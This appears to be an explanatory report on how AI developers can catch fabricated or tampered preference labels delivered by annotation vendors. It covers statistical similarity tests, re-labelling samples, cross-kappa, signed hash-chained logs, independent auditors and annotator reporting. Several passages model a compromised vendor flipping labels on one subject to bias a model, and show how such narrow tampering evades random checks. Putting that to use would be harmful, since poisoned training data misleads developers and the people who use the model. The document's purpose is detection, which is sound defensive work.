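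Carlisle also missed fabricated data in spreadsheets he had. He noticed repeated number sequences in one only at the paper's fourth revision, after which the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Another spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and he saw its copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. Labeling data has fewer columns to sort by, and a choice between A and B carries far less information than a blood pressure reading, so a developer should expect to miss more fabrication. Timestamps and written reasons partly make up for the missing information.

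Later work at the same journal supports the general finding. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley (2024) concluded that identifying problematic trials often depends on patient records, which are frequently unavailable after publication. The problematic trials each came from a single hospital or centre and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise looked much like the rest.

### When honest data looks copied

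Survey researchers have long argued about one of these tests. *Don't Get Duped* (Kuriakose and Robbins, 2015) uses it to look for survey companies that copy real interviews and change a few answers. Such copies are hard to detect by other means because their answers fit together as a real person's would. For each respondent, the test finds the other respondent with the most similar answers. If more than 5% of respondents match someone else on over 85% of the questions, Kuriakose and Robbins consider falsification likely.

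The 85% threshold was chosen for two reasons. In 100,000 simulated surveys, each with 1,000 people and 100 yes-or-no questions, a respondent's closest match with another respondent averaged 66% and never exceeded 85%. In two long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents had a match above 85%. The test flagged nearly one in five of the international surveys examined. *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) reports that this collection contained 1,008 national surveys, including some by the Pew Research Center.

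Pew disputed the result in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), pointing out that the simulations appeared to give every question an even split between yes and no, whereas real questions often have a popular answer. If two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they will match on all 100 less than 1% of the time, but on at least 85 of them more than 99% of the time. Close matches also become more common when a survey has fewer questions, fewer possible answers or more respondents.

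Pew's most persuasive evidence was a telephone survey of about 35,000 Americans on religion, in which supervisors monitored the interviewers live. Dimock (2016), Pew's president, reported in *Data Quality Deserves an Honest Discussion* that about four in ten Mormons matched another respondent on more than 85% of the questions. They matched because they held similar beliefs. Dimock called the one-in-five claim untrue. Pew had its own surveys to defend, but the Mormon example still shows that 85% can't serve as a fixed limit, though it doesn't prove that the flagged surveys were all genuine. Robbins continued to defend the method in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), arguing that near matches are suspicious as well as exact ones.

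A fixed limit would work even worse for preference labels, because normal agreement depends on how hard the comparisons are. Two honest annotators who agree 72% of the time would match on more than 85 of 100 shared comparisons only about once in 1,400 tries. If the comparisons were easy and they agreed 90% of the time, they would match on more than 85 about 93% of the time. A developer can set a fairer limit by comparing pairs of annotators within the batch. If most pairs match on about 72 items in 100 and one pair matches on 97, that pair needs explaining, whatever the usual rate is. This method fails if the vendor invented the whole batch, since every pair would then look equally normal.

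Even a good test can produce more false alarms than correct detections when fabrication is rare. Suppose 2% of batches are fabricated, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 batches, it would flag 18 fabricated and 49 honest, so nearly three out of four flags would be wrong. Simmons and colleagues recommend responding to a flag by checking several other indicators and questioning the vendor. This is sensible, although a dishonest vendor will have prepared answers.

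### Why ask for records that a vendor can fake?

Faking the raw data takes more work, and usually more people, than typing a false percentage into a report. Inventing 11,000 labels that pass the tests above takes a skilled programmer, and using human stand-ins means recruiting, coaching and paying them. Anyone who helps might later talk, as a whistleblower inside Op4G did.

Organising a fraud also creates evidence of it. The conspirators needed ID numbers, spreadsheets and emails to manage the ants, and investigators later recovered much of them. A vendor caught reporting a wrong percentage can blame a script, but it would have a much harder time explaining six weeks of labels from an annotator who doesn't exist.

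Keeping the raw records also lets a developer detect fabrication later, using checks the forger didn't anticipate. Carlisle discovered that three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered, only when he compared the spreadsheets while writing his paper. A developer that keeps old batches can likewise compare them with new ones, or test them with methods devised after the vendor delivered them.

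Data that passes every test may still be false. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for an online survey about mindfulness. After learning of the indictment, he called the FBI agent on the case. According to Retraction Watch, the agent told him that not all of the company's data was fake, but that there was no way to know how badly his own was affected. Victorson's team collected all the data again. The main findings held, with slightly different numbers, but the researchers could not have known that from the first data set.

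## Which checks do not depend on the vendor's records?

An AI developer can collect a small part of each batch again, as Victorson's team did with its whole survey. The developer draws delivered items at random, has people independent of the vendor label them again, and compares the two sets of labels. This re-labelling sample doesn't rely on logs, annotator codes or a quality report, so faking those doesn't help the vendor.

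### How many items to label again

Suppose a vendor claims that 5% of its labels are wrong, but the true rate is 20%. The developer decides in advance to check 60 random items and reject the batch if eight or more are wrong. It would reject the batch about 1% of the time if the claim were true and about 93% of the time at the real error rate. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 60 items from 100,000 are about as informative as 60 from 10,000.

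The same test is poor at detecting smaller exaggerations. If the true error rate were 8%, it would reject the batch only about 10% of the time. In their sampling paper, Klie and colleagues calculate that finding 5% errors in 100 items leaves a margin of about four percentage points either way, and that checking 200 items reduces it to about 2.75 points. In the earlier review of published datasets, Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. Only 18% of the reviewed papers with human annotators reported an error rate.

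A developer that only has to accept or reject a batch can check fewer items. Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method that the US military used to check equipment on delivery. The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it is willing to reject a good batch or accept a bad one. It can then inspect items one at a time and stop once the results are clear enough to decide. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset in which 6.4% of sentences had errors, with 1% as the acceptable rate and 3% as the unacceptable one. A fixed sample required 585 items, but one-at-a-time inspection needed only about 92 on average. The saving was smaller for a dataset with 2% errors, which is between the two limits. That dataset required about 462 items instead of 682.

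The people who re-label items also make mistakes. If they and the vendor's annotators each independently get 5% of two-way choices wrong, their answers will differ on 9.5% of items. A developer that counted every difference as a vendor error would reject an honest batch about one time in five, so someone has to look at each difference and decide who was right. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, a guide for teams that evaluate AI products, recommends giving one in-house expert the final say on quality. This approach works for questions with a definite answer, but on matters of taste the check only measures how often the vendor's annotators agree with that expert.

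Random samples are much worse at finding narrow tampering. If a vendor altered 50 labels in a batch of 10,000, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time. A sample of 600 would do so 95% of the time, but the developer might not recognise the altered labels as tampering. With an ordinary error rate of 5%, those 600 items would contain about three altered labels and 30 ordinary errors.

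Sampling by subject improves the odds of finding altered labels. If all 50 altered labels concern one subject with 400 items, a sample of 60 items from that subject will include seven or eight of them on average. The developer has to guess which subjects to check, but it can draw 60 items from each of the ten where a biased model would do the most harm, for a total of 600 items, the same as the larger random sample.

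The developer should draw the sample for relabeling after delivery, so that the vendor can't take extra care with those items. The new annotators shouldn't see the vendor's answers, and they should work from the developer's original instructions, not the vendor's training notes. Freelancers often work for several companies, so the developer should ask whether any of the new annotators worked on the original batch.

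### Comparisons with no right answer

Much preference work has no errors to count. In the running example, the vendor's honest annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, so an equally careful outsider would disagree with the delivered labels on about 28% of items. The developer therefore has to check whether outsiders disagree with the vendor's annotators more than people ordinarily disagree with each other.

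In the earlier example of a compromised vendor, someone reversed 200 labels in a subject with 400 comparisons. An outsider who relabelled 60 of those comparisons would match the delivered labels on about 30, compared with 43 if nobody had tampered. There would be 36 or fewer matches about 95% of the time with the reversals and 3% without them. Across the whole batch of 10,000, the same reversals would lower the match rate only from 72% to 71.1%. Even if the developer relabelled every item, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points, as large as the drop.

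Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a more general measure for two groups that label the same items. Their "cross-kappa" works like Cohen's kappa, but each pair of answers has one from each group. They then compare it with the agreement inside the groups:

similarity = cross-kappa / √(kappa in group 1 × kappa in group 2)

If the groups judge in the same way, all three kappas are about equal and similarity is 1, even if the kappas are low. Wong and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.5 as a typical kappa for preference judgments.

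This measure can expose the coordinated tampering that recalculation missed. In that example, both of the vendor's annotators gave the attacker's preferred answer on 20 of a subject's 40 shared items. If outsiders would choose that answer only 20% of the time, and A and B are equally common, the results look like this:

| Who is compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's two annotators | 86% | 0.72 |
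| Two outsiders | 72% | 0.44 |
| One person from each group | 46% | −0.08 |

Similarity is about −0.14. The vendor's own figure is the best of the three, which is why a developer needs the other two.

Groups can also differ for innocent reasons. Wong and colleagues tested their method on four million judgments of facial expressions from people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, partly to compare raters in different places. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) recommends repeating a data collection at different times and under different conditions to learn how stable its results are. A developer can also have the same outsiders label several subjects. If similarity is near 1 on nine of them and near zero on the tenth, a general difference in background or training probably doesn't explain the gap, though cultures might differ on that subject.

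### Recording labels as annotators give them

Labeling items again tests the answers but doesn't show how the vendor produced them. A developer can see that by having the vendor's annotators work in a tool the developer runs, as the *MENLO* researchers did. Microsoft has done this on a larger scale for years. It hosts the Universal Human Relevance System, a platform that connects directly to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker, according to Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. OpenAI has applied to trademark a labeling service called Feather. Tom's Guide's *What is OpenAI Feather* reports speculation that outside contractors use it, but OpenAI had given no details.

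A developer that runs its own labeling tool decides which annotator receives each item, hides earlier answers, and stores each raw label with a timestamp from its own clock. Because the vendor doesn't control these records, it can't delete disagreements or replace raw labels after adjudication.

A vendor that wants to keep its own tool can instead send the developer a copy of each event as it happens. This makes selective reporting harder because the vendor can't tell whether two annotators disagree until both have answered. To hide a disagreement, it would have to hold back the second answer until it had compared the two. If events are numbered and normally arrive within seconds, the developer can look for gaps and delays. But a vendor that controls the software could still send invented events.

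Neither method shows who is doing the labeling or what a manager told them. Op4G's stand-ins actually clicked through the surveys, and USIS entered its false review marks in its client's own system. The developer also has to analyse what it collects, build and support the tool, and give the vendor's staff accounts on its system. If the vendor might be compromised, those accounts should give access only to the labeling tasks.

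### Signed and time-stamped logs

If the vendor won't share its log during the project, the developer can at least make it hard to rewrite. The usual method relies on a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single label produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same one. It could work like this:

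1. Each evening, the vendor's software calculates a hash of that day's log together with the previous day's hash, so that the days form a chain.
2. The vendor signs the hash with a digital key, which ties it to the vendor, and sends it to the developer or to an independent time-stamping service.
3. When the developer or its auditor later receives the log, they recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones sent at the time.

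If someone changed an answer from the second week, the hashes for that day and every later day would no longer match. A USIS employee who wrote about changing earlier log entries could not have changed them undetected under this system. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so a vendor worried about trade secrets can send one every day and show the log only to an auditor.

Matching hashes show that the log hasn't changed since the vendor computed them, but not that its entries were true. If a vendor invents labels or leaves out events before signing the log, the hashes will still match. Hashing hourly instead of daily gives the vendor less time to leave out events. The check works only if the developer or an outside service receives each hash promptly, because a vendor that keeps all the hashes itself can change the log and recalculate the whole chain.

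### Who should choose and pay the checker?

A check is independent only if the person doing it is. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses and pays that person matters a great deal. Under a system that began in 1996, highly polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

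The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of about $900.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', ranging from about $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

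Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings just below the limit, airborne particles | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings just below the limit, airborne particles | 19% | 14% |

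The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audits under the old system were more than five times as likely to be falsely favourable as those under the new one. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers who rely on supplier audits, misstates this as "80% more likely".

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. But false reporting didn't stop, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

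The experiment can't show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the new system got all the parts at once. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with auditors.

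Gujarat later adopted much of the design. The research funder 3ie (2019) reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. National rules that followed in August 2025 also require random assignment, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine auditors' credibility.

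*The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), a blog post, argues that a test of single audits without rechecks would have been more useful than this experiment. It points out that committed research staff supervised the rechecks, and argues that auditing the auditors takes too much effort for weak public agencies to do on a large scale. The objection is fair for a regulator with thousands of plants, but less so for a developer that already has a data team and needs to check a few hundred labels a week.

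A developer shouldn't accept a certificate from an auditor that the vendor chose and paid. It can hire its own people to re-label the data, pay them a fixed fee regardless of what they find, and have someone else check a random fifth of their work. Telling the re-labelers about these checks probably helps too. If one of them falsifies ten answers, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be checked.

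The bonus carries over less well to labeling. A second team can measure pollution, but a preference has no physical level to check, so paying people to match a second opinion would encourage them to guess the popular answer. The developer could reserve bonuses for items with a clear answer. Bonuses also wouldn't change the motives of a compromised vendor, which may not care about money. Assigning items to outsiders at random would still make it harder for such a vendor to bribe the right person.

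A developer can also test the vendor secretly, because it supplies the items to be labeled. For example, it can add 50 comparisons in which its staff have put an obvious mistake in one response. Careful annotators might get 45 right, while people clicking at random would get about 25. The vendor can't drop the hard test items, because it doesn't know which items are tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it, but a pollution regulator can't easily do that to a factory's chimney.

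### What annotators know

Insiders exposed both USIS and Op4G. Annotators may know things that no sample of labels would reveal, such as whether they could see a colleague's answer, whether two people share an account, or whether a manager told them to prefer one kind of response. A developer can also ask to see the training notes annotators received and compare them with its own instructions.

Interviewing a few annotators may not be enough. If a manager gave secret instructions to four of 40 annotators, interviews with five chosen at random would include at least one of the four only 43% of the time. A question inside the labeling tool, answered privately, can reach all 40. The vendor shouldn't choose who takes part or sit in on interviews.

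Annotators can also explain poor quality that isn't caused by fraud. In a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers for the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given an expected time per task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented. But a developer could ask everyone on its own project the same questions.

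Many annotators have good reason to keep quiet. They often sign confidentiality agreements, and many can't easily risk losing income. The workers in that survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Outlook Business reports that the vendor GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 contract workers on a Google AI project after they sought better pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the US labor board, claiming unfair dismissal. Their dispute wasn't about falsified data, but other annotators may still conclude that complaining is risky.

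Annotators may also fear that a report will cause their colleagues to lose their jobs. Silva reports that Appen cut at least 100 direct employees after Google ended its contract with the company in 2024. Google had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. An annotator who expects the developer to cancel the contract has a strong reason to say nothing. A developer could reduce that fear by promising to pay for work already done and to help honest annotators move to another vendor on the same project.

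A contract can give annotators some protection by letting them contact the developer despite any confidentiality agreement, forbidding the vendor from punishing them for it, and allowing a penalty if it does. The developer should accept anonymous reports and never pass a name to the vendor. These terms matter because the law behind the USIS case covers fraud against the government, so it wouldn't normally help someone who reports a vendor for deceiving a private company.

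Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may come from people with a grudge. But if someone reports that reviewers are approving work unread, or that managers want a particular answer on one subject, the developer knows where to look. It can then relabel 60 items from that subject before accusing anyone.

### Cost and coverage

One of OpenAI's vendors pays freelancers at least $50 an hour, according to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, which quotes Business Insider. At that rate, and at four minutes per comparison, labeling 60 items again costs about $200. The other costs below are rough guesses:

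| Check | Cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person re-labels 60 random items | $200 | A high error rate across the batch | Narrow tampering and small exaggerations |
| Two people re-label 60 items in each of ten subjects | $4,000 | Many altered labels in one of those subjects | Other subjects, or a few altered labels |
| 50 planted items | A day or two of staff time | Careless or random answers | Bias on a subject without planted items |
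| Developer-run tool | Months of development, then support | Deleted, cancelled or overwritten answers | Secret instructions and shared accounts |
| Daily signed hashes | A few days of programming | Changes to the log after that day | Entries that were false from the start |
| Contact with annotators | Staff time, plus pay for the annotators' time | Secret instructions and fake reviews | Anything annotators never saw or are afraid to report |

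The $4,000 check adds less than 1% to the cost of a $500,000 contract. Expert work is far more expensive to check. Comparisons in OpenAI's *GDPval* took over an hour each. At that pace and the same hourly rate, having two experts re-label 600 items would cost at least $60,000. A developer with expert-labeled data might check only two or three randomly chosen subjects in each batch, so that the vendor can't predict which ones are safe to alter.
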